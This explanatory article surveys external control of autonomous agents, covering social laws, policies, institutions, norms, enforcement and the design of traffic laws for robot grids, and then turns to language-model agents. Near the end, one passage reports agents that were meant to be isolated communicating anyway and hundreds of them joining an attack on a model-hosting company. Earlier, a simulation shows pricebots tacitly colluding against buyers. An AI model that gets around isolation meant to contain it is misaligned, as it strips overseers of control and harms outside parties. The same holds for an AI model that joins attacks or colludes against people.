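# External control of autonomous agents: why it became necessary, and how policies, institutions and norms provide it

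## What does it mean to control an autonomous agent from outside?

External control of autonomous agents means governing programs and robots through rules built into and enforced by their environment, instead of by changing the programs themselves. The idea comes from research on multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies independent programs sharing an environment, and researchers now also apply it to agents built on language models. A speed camera works in a similar way, because it leads to a fine for anyone who speeds on one stretch of road without changing the driver's skill or character.

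An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, which usually come from a designer or owner. Philosophers disagree about what agency requires, particularly whether an agent must have intentions. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on the formal analysis of rule-making, reviews that dispute and leaves it open. For his purposes, it is enough that agents act on their environment, affect one another by doing so, and make choices that nobody can control directly. That definition includes very simple programs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) concerns more capable systems that plan and carry out tasks in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Such an agent can act on the world beyond its user, which a chatbot does not do, and can follow an instruction that leaves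 much unsaid, which a sorting routine cannot.

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. King's examples include a nation of human beings, a mixed team of people and robots, and a set of programs on people's phones that pool location and sound readings to detect large crowds. A phone agent that selfishly switches off the microphone to save its owner's battery makes the crowd detection less reliable. Agents can also cause trouble without being selfish. For example, drivers who wish each other well will still collide if some keep to the left and some to the right.

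Most of the difficulty arises in open systems, where agents built by different designers may enter and leave, and the operator cannot inspect or rewrite them. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) expect these agents to work for different principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf they act), so their goals may conflict. The agents decide for themselves whether to follow a rule, and some will be malicious or incompetent. Noriega and colleagues say regulation is useful where the same activities recur, the same rules apply to everyone present, and others can perceive what an agent does.

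### Inside and outside

External control consists of limits set and applied by something other than the agent's own decision procedure. Internal control changes the agent itself, as when its builders program it to cooperate, train it on chosen data or give it instructions. This can achieve a lot where one team owns every agent. King, for example, points to robots with no memory that still gather objects together because their simple reactions fit one another.

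Chan and colleagues compare internal control to driver training, and external control to traffic lights, roundabouts and camera-enforced speed limits. The external controls they propose include identifiers that tie an agent to a responsible person, as a number plate ties a car to its keeper, and ways to undo an agent's actions. They regard the two kinds of control as complementary. For instance, a certification scheme could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, as a browser flags a website without a secure connection, which would give builders a reason to add them.

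Many designs combine external and internal control. Some programmers build agents that read the external rules of whatever system they join and weigh them in their own deliberation about what to do. In *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues see a case for sharing regulation further between an outside authority and the agents in settings such as smart cities. The authority often cannot prescribe for every situation there without greatly reducing the agents' autonomy, and agents that regulate themselves have only a limited view of the whole system.

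### The warehouse

A rule imposed from outside can still depend entirely on the agents' own code. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz built a scenario around this weakness.

A designer is setting up a warehouse where artificial agents will work. She builds some robots to use and maintain it, and other designers' agents will come there to obtain equipment. To let them all work efficiently side by side, she introduces social laws, which are restrictions on the actions open to all agents, fixed at design time. Several are traffic laws that regulate movement through the building. Another requires agents to return every tool they have used to its designated storage area. She programs her own robots to follow these laws and expects the other designers to do the same. The laws keep work in the warehouse running smoothly.

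Then a new designer arrives, whose corporate bosses want better performance. He decides to exploit the rules that everyone else follows, and builds an agent that maximises its own results regardless of the social laws. The agent saves time by not making the trip to return tools, and other agents fail in their tasks because the tools they need are missing.

The newcomer exploits his knowledge of the social law, which lets him predict how every law-abiding agent will behave. Brafman and Tennenholtz quantify the temptation with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose between cooperating and taking advantage. The entries below are the payoffs to the first agent.

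| | The other agent obeys | The other agent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent obeys** | 2 | −10 |
| **First agent exploits** | 10 | −5 |

If everyone obeys, everyone earns 2 at each meeting. The first agent to break the law earns 10, while its partner loses 10. Exploiting gives an agent a higher payoff whether its partner obeys (10 rather than 2) or also exploits (−5 rather than −10). Brafman and Tennenholtz call such law-breakers "malicious", but a designer who cares only about his own results has reason to make even a simple robot break the law.

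The law failed because nothing outside the robots enforced it, so it bound only those robots whose designers had chosen to write it in. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2007) accordingly classifies social laws as internalised control. The warehouse designer can reprogram her own robots but not the newcomer's agent, so Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that she have some of her robots punish any agent that breaks the law. The punishment has to be hardwired, and the other designers have to know about it beforehand.

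### Policy, institution and norm

Using robots that punish violations is one way to enforce the tool rule through the surroundings of the newcomer's robot instead of his code. Researchers have developed several others, and three words recur in their work.

A policy is a machine-readable rule, kept apart from the agent's code, that permits, forbids or requires an action under stated conditions. The warehouse designer could give the exit gate's computer the rule that a robot with a tool signed out may not leave. When a robot arrives, the computer checks the loan record and opens the gate only if the rule allows it. Because the rule is data, she can change it overnight, for example to exempt repair robots, without rewriting any robot's code. Fornara and Balke-Visser, in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), put this ease of change first among the advantages of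 storing rules as data.

An institution is a connected set of rules that defines roles, valid actions and their consequences for everyone who takes part. The tool rule alone leaves questions open, such as who may borrow and what completes a return, and an institution settles them together. It might create the roles of borrower and storekeeper, with rights and duties that stay the same whichever robot fills them. It might also provide that setting a wrench on its own shelf counts as returning it, while dropping it nearby does not. The philosopher John Searle gave such rules their usual form, "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a raised hand counts as a bid in an auction but not in a classroom. King gives the example of chess, where a player can physically push a rook along a diagonal, but this does not count as a move under the rules of the institution. Researchers use the term "electronic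 institution" when software runs the institution and all interaction passes through it.

A norm states what agents ought to do, ought not to do or may do, and an agent can in principle violate it. "A borrower ought to return every tool to its storage area" is a norm, and it remains in force even while the newcomer's robot drives off with the wrench. Boella and colleagues call norms soft constraints for this reason. They quote Meyer and Wieringa's earlier complaint that specifications of computer systems often just rule out illegal behaviour, even though it is very important to specify what should happen when such behaviour occurs anyway. Norms allow for such a provision, for example that a borrower that keeps a tool loses the right to borrow another.

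The literature uses these terms more loosely. Boissier and Tessier, in *Norms and Agents*, list organisations, policies, norms and institutions as models of regulation. De Vos (2025), in the lecture slides *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, defines an organisation as an instance of an institution, an institution as a set of norms, and a norm as something that guides or regulates behaviour. In her scheme, the robots working in the warehouse form an organisation, the rulebook is the institution and the tool rule is one of its norms. Fornara and Balke-Visser at one point write "norms/policies" as if the words were interchangeable. The families also overlap in practice, since an institution may well use the policy on the gate computer to apply one of its norms.

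"Policy" is the word most likely to mislead, because it has a second, nearly opposite sense. Singh (2024), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, uses it for a principal's own way of deciding what to do, and contrasts it with the shared norms that the principal may violate. Brafman and Tennenholtz use it similarly in the second half of their paper, where a "teaching policy" is a function that selects an agent's next action, based on the whole history of play if necessary. "Regulation" is nearly as ambiguous. Noriega and colleagues reserve it for rules that agents can break, whereas Yan and colleagues also count physically preventing a breach.

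### How anyone can control something autonomous

Regimentation makes a violation impossible, for example with a gate that stays shut when a robot is carrying a borrowed tool. Enforcement leaves the violation possible but detects it and responds, for example by refusing to lend the robot another tool.

An agent can be controlled from outside and still be autonomous, because external control acts on the agent's options and leaves the choice among them to the agent. Regimentation removes some options and enforcement attaches penalties to others, and the agent then chooses from what is left by its own procedure. Yan and colleagues write that an agent's deliberations "may be influenced but not controlled", and Noriega and colleagues speak of "control despite autonomy".

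The warehouse game shows how such a penalty works. A punishing robot responds to a known law-breaker by exploiting it in return. The law-breaker then earns −5 where obedience would have earned it 2, a loss of 7. Against a robot that merely obeys, it earns 10 instead, a gain of 8. If every robot is equally likely to meet every other, and law-breakers gain nothing from meeting each other, exploitation stops being worthwhile once the ratio of punishers to merely obedient robots exceeds 8 to 7. Nobody has changed the newcomer's code, and his robot can still keep the wrench, but a designer who cares only about performance would now program it to bring the wrench back. Maintaining the penalty is demanding because more than half of the law-abiding robots must be able to detect breaches and change their behaviour in response, though a heavier punishment would require fewer of them.

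External control can leave an agent with more or less autonomy. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, writing in the same issue of the Journal of Applied Logics, judge that regimentation reduces autonomy significantly and that sanctions preserve more of it, because the agent can still break the rule. But a fine that no owner could afford leaves about as little choice as making the violation impossible.

Fines also work only on agents that respond to them. Brafman and Tennenholtz's analysis of punishment assumes that uncontrolled agents maximise expected payoff. An incompetent agent does not, and a robot whose faulty sensor identifies every shelf as the right one will keep misplacing wrenches however large the fine. In such a case, someone else has to pay. Noriega and colleagues treat agents in commerce as representatives, so the rules apply to the people behind them, much as a business owner is responsible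 for a government filing that an accountant prepared. The newcomer's bosses, whose demand for better performance had led him to ignore the rule, would then pay for the missing wrench.

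## Why was the agents' own programming no longer enough?

Until the mid-1980s, researchers who studied several programs working together usually assumed that the programs would help one another. Their field, distributed artificial intelligence, divided a task among several programs to finish it sooner or to do what one program could not do alone. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed in *Deals Among Rational Agents* that virtually everyone in the field gave these programs, or agents, identical or at least non-conflicting goals. The agents passed on useful data and carried out tasks on request. The remaining difficulties were technical, such as deciding which data to share or keeping two agents from using the same resource at once, and a designer who controlled all the programs could solve them by writing the programs better.

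Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. They pointed out that an automated secretary arranging a meeting with someone else's secretary has to represent its own owner's wishes. Vehicles from two NATO allies may meet while pursuing different goals, and even robots building the same space station can get in each other's way when fuel runs low. In all these cases the conflict is only partial, so the agents may still be able to strike a bargain. Looking back on Hebrew University's early research, Rosenschein described the change as expanding the field to include self-interested agents.

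### Deals and open systems

In Rosenschein and Genesereth's model, each agent lists the joint outcomes it would accept, and any outcome on every list can become the deal. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks one. In the warehouse game, where two obedient robots earn 2 each and two exploiters lose 5 each, the newcomer's robot can offer two outcomes, "I exploit and you obey" and "we both obey". The other robot makes the same two offers with the roles reversed. Only "we both obey" is on both lists, so it becomes the deal and each robot earns 2 instead of losing 5. Rosenschein and Genesereth prove this result for any prisoner's dilemma in which the agents are rational and know this about each other.

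The proof depends on promises being binding. Once the agents have a deal, they are, in the paper's words, "compelled to carry out their part". Otherwise, the newcomer's robot could promise to obey, keep the wrench anyway and earn 10. Rosenschein and Genesereth had dropped the assumption that agents are benevolent, so they needed something outside the agents to enforce their promises. They assumed this enforcement without designing a mechanism for it.

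Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at MIT, came to a related problem by thinking about large computer networks. Hewitt and de Jong (1982) predicted in *Open Systems* that applications would consist of subsystems developed separately because of competition, different goals and responsibilities, economics and geographical distance. These subsystems would have nothing in common except the ability to communicate.

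In *The challenge of open systems* (1985, reprinted 1990), Hewitt described open systems as ones that keep adding computers, users and software. The computers, people and agencies in them cannot see each other's internal information, so each has to make its own decisions. Their stores of knowledge always contradict one another, because the parties hold different beliefs and nobody can update every store at once.

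A central controller in such a system would have neither access to the parts nor a consistent picture of the whole. In the warehouse, for example, the loan record might show a wrench as missing while the robot's memory shows it as returned, and the designer could not look inside the robot to find out why. Hewitt thought open systems needed methods closer to organisational design and management than to the artificial intelligence of his day. *Offices are Open Systems* (Hewitt, 1987) proposed making due process central to how organisations handle information.

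### Agents loose on the network

Programs written by strangers soon began to interact on the World Wide Web. In 1993 and 1994, web robots, which move from page to page by following links, visited servers whose operators did not want them. Some swamped a server with rapid requests, and others fetched the same files repeatedly. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) addressed this by letting a server's operator list off-limits areas in a simple text file, which a cooperative robot reads and follows. The GNU project's copy of the standard describes it as a consensus, dated 30 June 1994, between most robot authors and other interested people on a mailing list. Three days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE*, a message to other web developers, that most robots in operation already used the standard or would support it soon.

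The file sets a rule from outside the robot, but the rule has no effect unless the robot's author has programmed the robot to obey it, so the standard does not provide external control. The document includes a warning that nobody enforces the standard and that some robots may not use it.

In the same year, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how to stop an agent from doing damage while carrying out an order. In their example, a user tells a softbot, or software robot, to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

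Their solution was to put two kinds of constraint into the agent's planner, the part that works out a sequence of actions. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make a stated condition false, even under a direct order. A "restore" constraint requires the agent to put things back by the time it finishes, unless this conflicts with the order. Before adding an action, the planner checks the action's effects against every dont-disturb constraint. If deleting a file would break the rule about backups, the planner can copy the file to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free space.

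A restore constraint would suit the warehouse's tool rule, and Weld and Etzioni mention returning utensils to their place. But it only works if the agent's builder includes it, and the newcomer had good reason to leave it out. Their method also assumes that the agent has complete information and is the only cause of change in its world. In a shared system, another program might erase the tape after the softbot had made its copy. Weld and Etzioni considered having an agent guard against harm done by others as well, but saw that it would not know the others' goals and might tidy things away while someone was still using them.

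### When sound agents produce a bad result

In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart (1999) studied effects that came from agents interacting, rather than from one agent acting by itself, as with Weld and Etzioni's harmful softbot. A shopbot searches many online sellers for the lowest price. Greenwald and Kephart expected sellers to respond with pricebots, programs that keep adjusting prices to maximise profit, and simulated such a market.

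Their market had five sellers and 1,000 buyers. The product cost 0.50 to make, and every buyer would pay up to 1.00. A quarter of the buyers chose a seller at random, while the rest used shopbots to find the cheapest. The sellers used one of three methods to set their prices:

- The equilibrium method drew each price at random from a distribution that Greenwald and Kephart had calculated in advance. If every seller did this, none could expect to earn more by choosing its price differently without seeing the others' prices.
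- The best-reply method chose whatever price would earn most if the other sellers kept their current prices.
- The trial-and-error method moved the price a little in one direction and carried on until profit fell, then reversed. It needed no information about buyers or rivals.

The table gives the results when all five sellers used the same method. Profit is per item sold in the whole market, so adding the five sellers' profits to the production cost gives the average price.

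| Method used by all five sellers | Profit per seller | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.0255 | 0.63 |
| Best reply | 0.0515 | 0.76 |
| Trial and error | 0.0841 | 0.92 |

Best-reply sellers fell into repeating price wars. Starting near 1.00, each seller undercut the others by a tiny amount until the price reached about 0.53. Undercutting was then no longer profitable, so one seller raised its price back to 1.00 and the others followed.

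Trial-and-error sellers ended up charging nearly the highest price that buyers would accept, as if they had formed a cartel. A price war between two of them stopped easily, because a seller that cut its price without getting below its rival lost money and raised it again. The rival then found that it could raise its price too. Greenwald and Kephart noted that this tacit collusion was legal, since the agents had never communicated. Each program did what its owner wanted, and inspecting a single one would have revealed nothing wrong, but buyers paid 0.92 on average for something that cost 0.50 to make.

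This was a simple simulation, and the high prices were fragile. When Greenwald and Kephart put a best-reply seller among trial-and-error sellers, it did much better and the others' profits fell considerably. They also found that a seller who changed prices faster than the others earned more. They feared an arms race in which pricebots sent shopbots a million or more queries an hour and overloaded the system. They warned that web crawlers' voluntary etiquette could be "trampled" in the rush for advantage.

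Nicholas Jennings, in *On agent-based software engineering* (2000), treated unpredictable interaction as a general drawback of building software from agents. Agents decide while they are running whether to interact, with whom and when. An agent that receives a request may agree, refuse or make a counter-proposal. A designer therefore cannot know the pattern of interactions in advance, and cannot predict what the whole system will do just by understanding each agent separately. Jennings thought designers needed to describe a system at the level of its organisation as well as its individual agents.

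In *Engineering Social Order* (2000), Cristiano Castelfranchi treated order among agents as an engineering problem in its own right. Computer scientists tended to approach it through rigid rules, restrictive infrastructure and security devices. Castelfranchi accepted that these had a place, but expected decentralised social control, in which agents control one another, to be among the most effective approaches.

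### What the four reasons require

This history contains four reasons to look beyond the agents' own programming: their designers have conflicting interests, outsiders cannot inspect them, agents that each work properly can produce harmful results together, and someone has to answer for what they do. These reasons differ in strength. A reason makes external control necessary if the designers could not solve the problem with any program change they would willingly make. If such a change exists but would be more expensive or less reliable than external control, the reason only favours external control.

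Conflicting interests require external control only in some situations. Once most robots keep to the left of an aisle, even a designer who would have preferred the right has good reason to make robots keep left, because they would otherwise collide with the others. The tool rule is different because a robot always does better by exploiting it than by obeying it. A designer who cares only about performance will not program obedience, so someone else has to make exploitation less rewarding, as Brafman and Tennenholtz's punishing robots do, or make it impossible.

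Being unable to inspect an agent's code is a reason to favour external control, but does not by itself make it necessary. A robot with secret code causes no trouble if its owner also wants the tools back on their shelves. If the code were published, the warehouse's designer could read in advance that the newcomer's robot was going to keep the wrench, but she would still need a gate or a penalty to do anything about it. Secrecy prevents her from checking programs before they enter, so control shifts towards behaviour that others can observe, such as a robot leaving with a tool. An owner could agree to an inspection by a trusted certifier, but other people would then be relying on an outside body again.

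Harmful joint results also favour external control without making it necessary, as long as everyone affected would gain from a remedy. If robots that each take the shortest route keep blocking the same aisle, a single owner can give them all a better route plan, and several owners can agree on one because they all lose time in the jam. An outside traffic controller might still be cheaper or react faster. The pricebots are a harder case because they harm buyers, who do not program any of the sellers' agents. The sellers profit from high prices and have no reason to reprogram their agents to avoid them. A more aggressive competitor might bring prices down, but buyers cannot count on one appearing. Here too, a conflict of interests makes external control necessary, because only an outside rule can reliably protect the buyers.

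Responsibility always requires something external, because code cannot make an owner liable. A robot can log where it left each tool and announce whom it works for, but both the log and the announcement may be false, and neither determines whether the owner has to pay for a missing wrench. That depends on a rule that binds people and a reliable way to connect the robot to one of them, such as the identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose. This external control is modest, since it leaves the robot as free to act as before, but it gives the owner a reason to program it carefully.

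The robot exclusion standard shows how a voluntary rule can come to need outside enforcement. Koster told eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* that the standard was meant only to let server administrators give information to a robot, not to guarantee that robots would comply. The online auction company eBay later relied on it in court. Its lawyer Jay Monahan said that the company had compared the standard to a no-trespassing sign and that the court had agreed. A robot's owner now had to consider the legal risk of ignoring the standard, even though the text file itself had not changed.

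### Can agents coordinate by themselves?

Many researchers have hoped to manage with little or no authority over the agents. A central decision-maker can become a bottleneck, and the whole system may collapse if it fails. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give both reasons for preferring rules that need no central decision-maker in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996). Coordination can instead come from the agents' incentives, from learning or from their designers' voluntary promises.

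The easiest problems are those where all the agents want to coordinate and only have to agree on how. Rosenschein and Genesereth discuss a game with two equally good joint plans, in which agents do badly if they pick different ones. Agents that cannot communicate have no way to choose between the plans. If they can at least identify themselves, a common rule solves the problem, such as letting the agent whose name comes first alphabetically take the first action. The rule needs no enforcement because no agent gains by breaking it.

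Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that different people have programmed the agents to pursue different goals, and try to design interactions so that agents benefit from cooperating even when their interests conflict. They do this by designing the protocol, which sets the deals agents may make and the order of offers and counter-offers. Each agent's designer remains free to choose a strategy within the protocol, as a chess player chooses moves within the rules. A good protocol is stable, meaning that no designer can do better by replacing the recommended strategy with a manipulative one. Stability matters most in an open system, because it lets new agents arrive with new goals without upsetting the other agents' behaviour.

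Such a protocol has to work even when agents have private information. Two cars approaching a junction can tell from their lanes where each wants to go, but neither knows how much getting through is worth to the other, and a car might gain by misstating this. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict and a tolerant way of handling these declarations. The strict one is more stable but less efficient, so discouraging manipulation involves a trade-off even when no one polices the agents.

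Such incentives work only if the designers want roughly what the analysis assumes, their agents are competent enough to pursue it, and all the agents use the protocol. A car that can force its way through the junction does not need to declare anything. Something must therefore keep agents to the permitted moves, and to that extent a protocol is itself a form of external control. Its advantage is that it can leave agents' choices within those limits to self-interest.

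Markets rely on a similar combination. *Markets and Computation* (1988), by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, proposes them as a foundation for open systems because prices can combine many parties' local decisions into behaviour that works well overall. But Miller and Drexler also attribute markets' success in spreading cooperation to their distinctive rules, such as the suppression of force and the protection of trademarks. Greenwald and Kephart likewise suggest that shopbots could avoid overload by charging pricebots for information. The fee would discourage needless queries without anyone deciding which ones were needless, provided that shopbots could refuse programs that did not pay.

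Learning leaves less for the designer to work out, since agents can discover by experience what works. It requires repeated encounters and feedback that arrives soon enough to be useful. Most importantly, the behavior that earns the learner a reward must also be good for others. The trial-and-error pricebots learned successfully from their own profits, and buyers paid more as a result. Learning would be more promising for robots that keep blocking an aisle, because each robot loses time in the jam and can notice when another route is faster.

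Voluntary promises can also achieve a lot, as the quick adoption of the robot exclusion standard shows. Conditions in 1994 were favourable. Many of the robots' authors discussed the matter on one mailing list, and complying was only a small burden. According to Koster, the main worry was that out-of-control robots would overload weak servers, which few authors can have wanted. A promise is less reliable once breaking it becomes profitable, as Greenwald and Kephart feared would happen with crawlers in a competitive market. It must then be backed either by partners who can detect a breach and withdraw their cooperation, or by the binding force that Rosenschein and Genesereth assumed.

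There is therefore a good case for trying the bottom-up approach first where agents meet often, can see what the others do and lose by breaking the rules. It also reduces the enforcement an outside authority has to provide elsewhere. It is weakest when an agent can take its gain and leave, or when the harm falls on people who have no agent in the system.

### The same reasons with language-model agents

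*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) examines what may go wrong as companies and individuals deploy large numbers of advanced agents that interact. It distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents fail to work together even though their goals are compatible. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate against the interests of other people, as the pricebots in effect did.

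Several of the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list would have been familiar to the earlier researchers. One is commitment problems, where agents miss a beneficial deal because they cannot make credible promises. Rosenschein and Genesereth avoided this by making promises binding. Another is information asymmetry, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein's cars are a small example of it. The list also includes destabilising dynamics and selection pressures, and Greenwald and Kephart's simulations had already produced price wars and an advantage for whoever changed prices fastest.

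Language models make it harder to rely on inspection. In the open systems Hewitt described, the parties had no access to one another's internals, but even a developer with access to all of a language model's parameters cannot reliably predict from them how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. This strengthens the case for monitoring and limiting what agents do, but it does not show that every agent needs such limits. For example, an agent that can only draft text for its owner to read poses little danger to other people's systems.

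Internal control has become easier in one respect. An owner can tell a language-model agent in ordinary words to respect other people's property, whereas Weld and Etzioni had to write a logical constraint and modify a planner. But the owner still chooses whether to give this instruction, and one who profits from exploitation can omit it or give the opposite one. Experiments can test whether agents follow such instructions as reliably as they follow enforced rules.

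Responsibility is also harder to assign when agents pass work to one another. Suppose one company's agent collects prices, a second company's agent summarises them incorrectly, and a third company's agent places a ruinous order based on the summary. Each owner can blame the other two. Better programming might make the mistake rarer, but the companies would still need records that others can trust and a rule about who bears the loss.

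Interaction between agents has now caused harm outside simulations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents which were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated during a test, and that hundreds of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All of these agents belonged to OpenAI, so agents can cause harm together even without rival owners. Their isolation was meant as an external control, and the agents got around it.

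## Can the rules be worked out before the agents run?

In the early 1990s, Yoram Moses, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed preventing conflicts between agents before they start work. A designer studies the environment, chooses a social law and publishes it. Everyone who builds an agent for that environment then programs it to obey the law. Each builder gives up some freedom, but can rely on the other agents to behave in certain ways.

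Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, arrived at the idea of setting rules in advance by rejecting two extremes. One is to have a single programmer dictate what every robot does. Stanford's Gofer project planned to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots that members of a department would program individually, and nobody would want to reprogram them all whenever one joined or left. The other is to let people program their robots freely and have the robots resolve conflicts as they arise. The robots could appeal to a central controller, which might be overloaded with requests, or negotiate with one another, possibly at every step. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

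### What makes a law useful

Moses and Tennenholtz (1995), in *Artificial Social Systems*, give a simple formal model of social laws. At any moment, each agent is in one of a finite number of states, which describe its situation from its own point of view. In a state s, the agent can physically perform any action in a set A(s). All the agents act at once, and their states and actions together determine each agent's next state. A social law replaces each set A(s) with a subset A′(s) of permitted actions, which may be all of A(s).

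A goal is a state that an agent wants to reach, and a plan assigns an action to each state the agent may find itself in. A plan guarantees a goal if the agent will reach it whatever the other agents do. Without a law, there is often no such plan. For example, no robot can be sure of crossing a junction safely if a robot waiting at the side may drive in at any moment. A law that makes the waiting robot give way removes this danger. A social law is useful if, when all agents obey it, each agent has a permitted plan for each of its goals that guarantees that goal.

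Shoham and Tennenholtz write a law as a list of pairs, each made up of an action and a condition. The law forbids the action in every state where the condition holds. The warehouse designer could start her tool rule with the action "put down the tool" and the condition "the robot is not at the tool's storage area".

This ban is not enough, because a robot could obey it and still carry the wrench forever. In Moses and Tennenholtz's scheme, a designer creates a duty by removing every alternative to it, including doing nothing. Once a robot had finished with the wrench, its only permitted action would be the next step towards the shelf. Other robots would still have no plan guaranteed to get them the wrench unless the law also limited how long each robot could keep it and made robots queue for it. If at most five robots can be ahead in the queue, and each may keep the wrench for ten minutes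 including the trip back, a robot that joins the queue will have it within fifty minutes.

Agents must also be able to follow the law. Moses and Tennenholtz require that an agent can always tell which actions the law permits, can physically perform them, and always has at least one permitted action. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a law against littering assumes that agents can recognise litter.

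The main difficulty is deciding how much to restrict. Forbidding all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also keep robots from reaching their destinations. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for a compromise the "golden mean" problem, and expect most environments to have several acceptable answers. The designer must also decide which goals deserve protection. In their example, a good law lets everyone who wants a piece of birthday cake have one, but lets no one eat the whole cake.

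### Traffic laws on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the approach on robots moving around a square grid, which could represent the paths in a warehouse. At each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they occupy the same square. Each robot receives destinations at unpredictable times and tries to reach them quickly, or with little energy.

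If the robots cannot sense one another, a very strict law will keep them apart. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed route that snakes through all the squares, going left along one row and right along the next, then returns to its start up the right-hand column. All the robots advance one square at the same moment, so they stay the same distance apart along the route and cannot collide. Every robot eventually visits every square, but travel is slow. On a 20-by-20 grid the route has 400 squares, and a robot that needs to return to the square it has just left must make 399 moves.

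Another of their laws gives robots more choice, still without sensors, if there are fewer robots than rows. Each robot sets off from a fixed square near the bottom right corner and takes any shortest path to the top left corner that stays out of the top row until the end. It then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column. Every step along a shortest path brings a robot one square closer to the top left corner, so a robot that set off earlier is always closer than one that set off later. The two can never be in the same square, even though neither knows the other's path. A circuit of the 20-by-20 grid takes 76 moves. A robot can choose a path that passes through several destinations, but if they do not all lie on one shortest path, it has to leave some for the next circuit.

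Robots that can sense others one square away can travel more directly, as long as there are few of them for the size of the grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz's law for this case divides the grid into blocks separated by one-way main roads, with neighbouring roads running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. Robots may turn only a small, fixed number of times before entering a block. They enter the block at one corner, wait for a set time and then follow shortest paths to another corner, which keeps them apart in the same way as on the large circuit.

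Under this law, a trip on an n-by-n grid that would take a robot t time steps if it were alone takes about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long. On long trips the robot uses almost no extra energy, because it can switch off its engine during the compulsory wait. The wait can be dropped if restarting adds little time. For example, if the first move after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary move, a trip without the wait takes only about 1.5 times as long as it would on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that building robots that accelerate quickly and efficiently might matter more than giving them sophisticated communication.

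They described the grid as idealised, and their guarantees depend on every robot moving exactly as the law requires. If one robot broke down on the snaking route, the robot behind it could not detect the breakdown and would drive into it.

### How hard it is to find a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz devised these traffic laws by hand. To have a computer find a useful law, a designer would describe the agents' states, actions and goals, and ask for restrictions that leave every goal reachable. Moses and Tennenholtz proved that this problem is NP-complete, even for two agents. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

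Trying every possible law soon becomes hopeless as the number of situations grows. If a law has to permit or forbid an action in each of 40 situations, there are 2⁴⁰ possible laws, more than a trillion. Ten more situations multiply that number by 1,024.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a designer may still find a good law for a particular warehouse. Some useful laws, such as keeping to the right, are obvious without a search. Moses and Tennenholtz regarded their result as fairly positive. If the designer proposes a law together with the plans that agents would use under it, a computer can verify the proposal efficiently, so she can proceed by trial and error. She only has to do this once, before the system starts, and has far more time and computing power than a robot stuck in an aisle. Leaving the robots to resolve their conflicts would not necessarily be easier, because finding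 a compromise among arbitrary conflicting plans can be just as hard.

A designer can also simplify the problem. She can alter the building, for example by adding traffic lights or widening an aisle. Or she can provide a small set of standard routines that never interfere with one another, and require agents to build their plans from these. Moses and Tennenholtz give the example of a routine for filling a glass with water. If it begins with joining the queue for the sink, even a slow agent will get its turn. The designer then only has to check how the routines interact, and a robot's programmer can combine them freely.

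Planning ahead works less well when the environment keeps changing, and a designer may have to revise the law while the system runs. Moses and Tennenholtz also accepted that nobody can foresee every situation, and that preventing a conflict sometimes takes more effort than resolving it. They therefore wanted a complete social system to include rules for handling the conflicts that still occur.

### Finding and checking laws by computer

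Researchers first automated the search for useful laws in particular kinds of environment. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) presented an algorithm that generates such laws for grids with obstacles. It works for any obstacles as long as the grid is "2-connected", meaning that blocking any single square would not cut one part of the grid off from another.

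Later work used general planning languages. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, trace this approach to a 2017 paper by Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz. That paper described agents in a version of STRIPS, a language that lists the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. The question of whether agents can rely on a law was then translated into an ordinary planning problem, which existing software could solve. In 2020, Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas automated the search for laws by trying different sets of forbidden actions. When a proposed law failed, they obtained a counterexample, a sequence of events that the law should have prevented. Their program then only had to consider forbidding actions in that sequence.

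Other researchers looked for laws that restrict agents as little as possible. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) argued that a law with fewer constraints gives an agent more flexibility when its abilities or objectives change. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) showed how to treat the search for such laws as a problem about networks. In its example, each of three factories must dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Giving each factory its own day would protect the fish, but it takes six bans, two for each factory. Three bans are enough if they stop factory A from dumping on day one, factory B on day two and factory C on day three.

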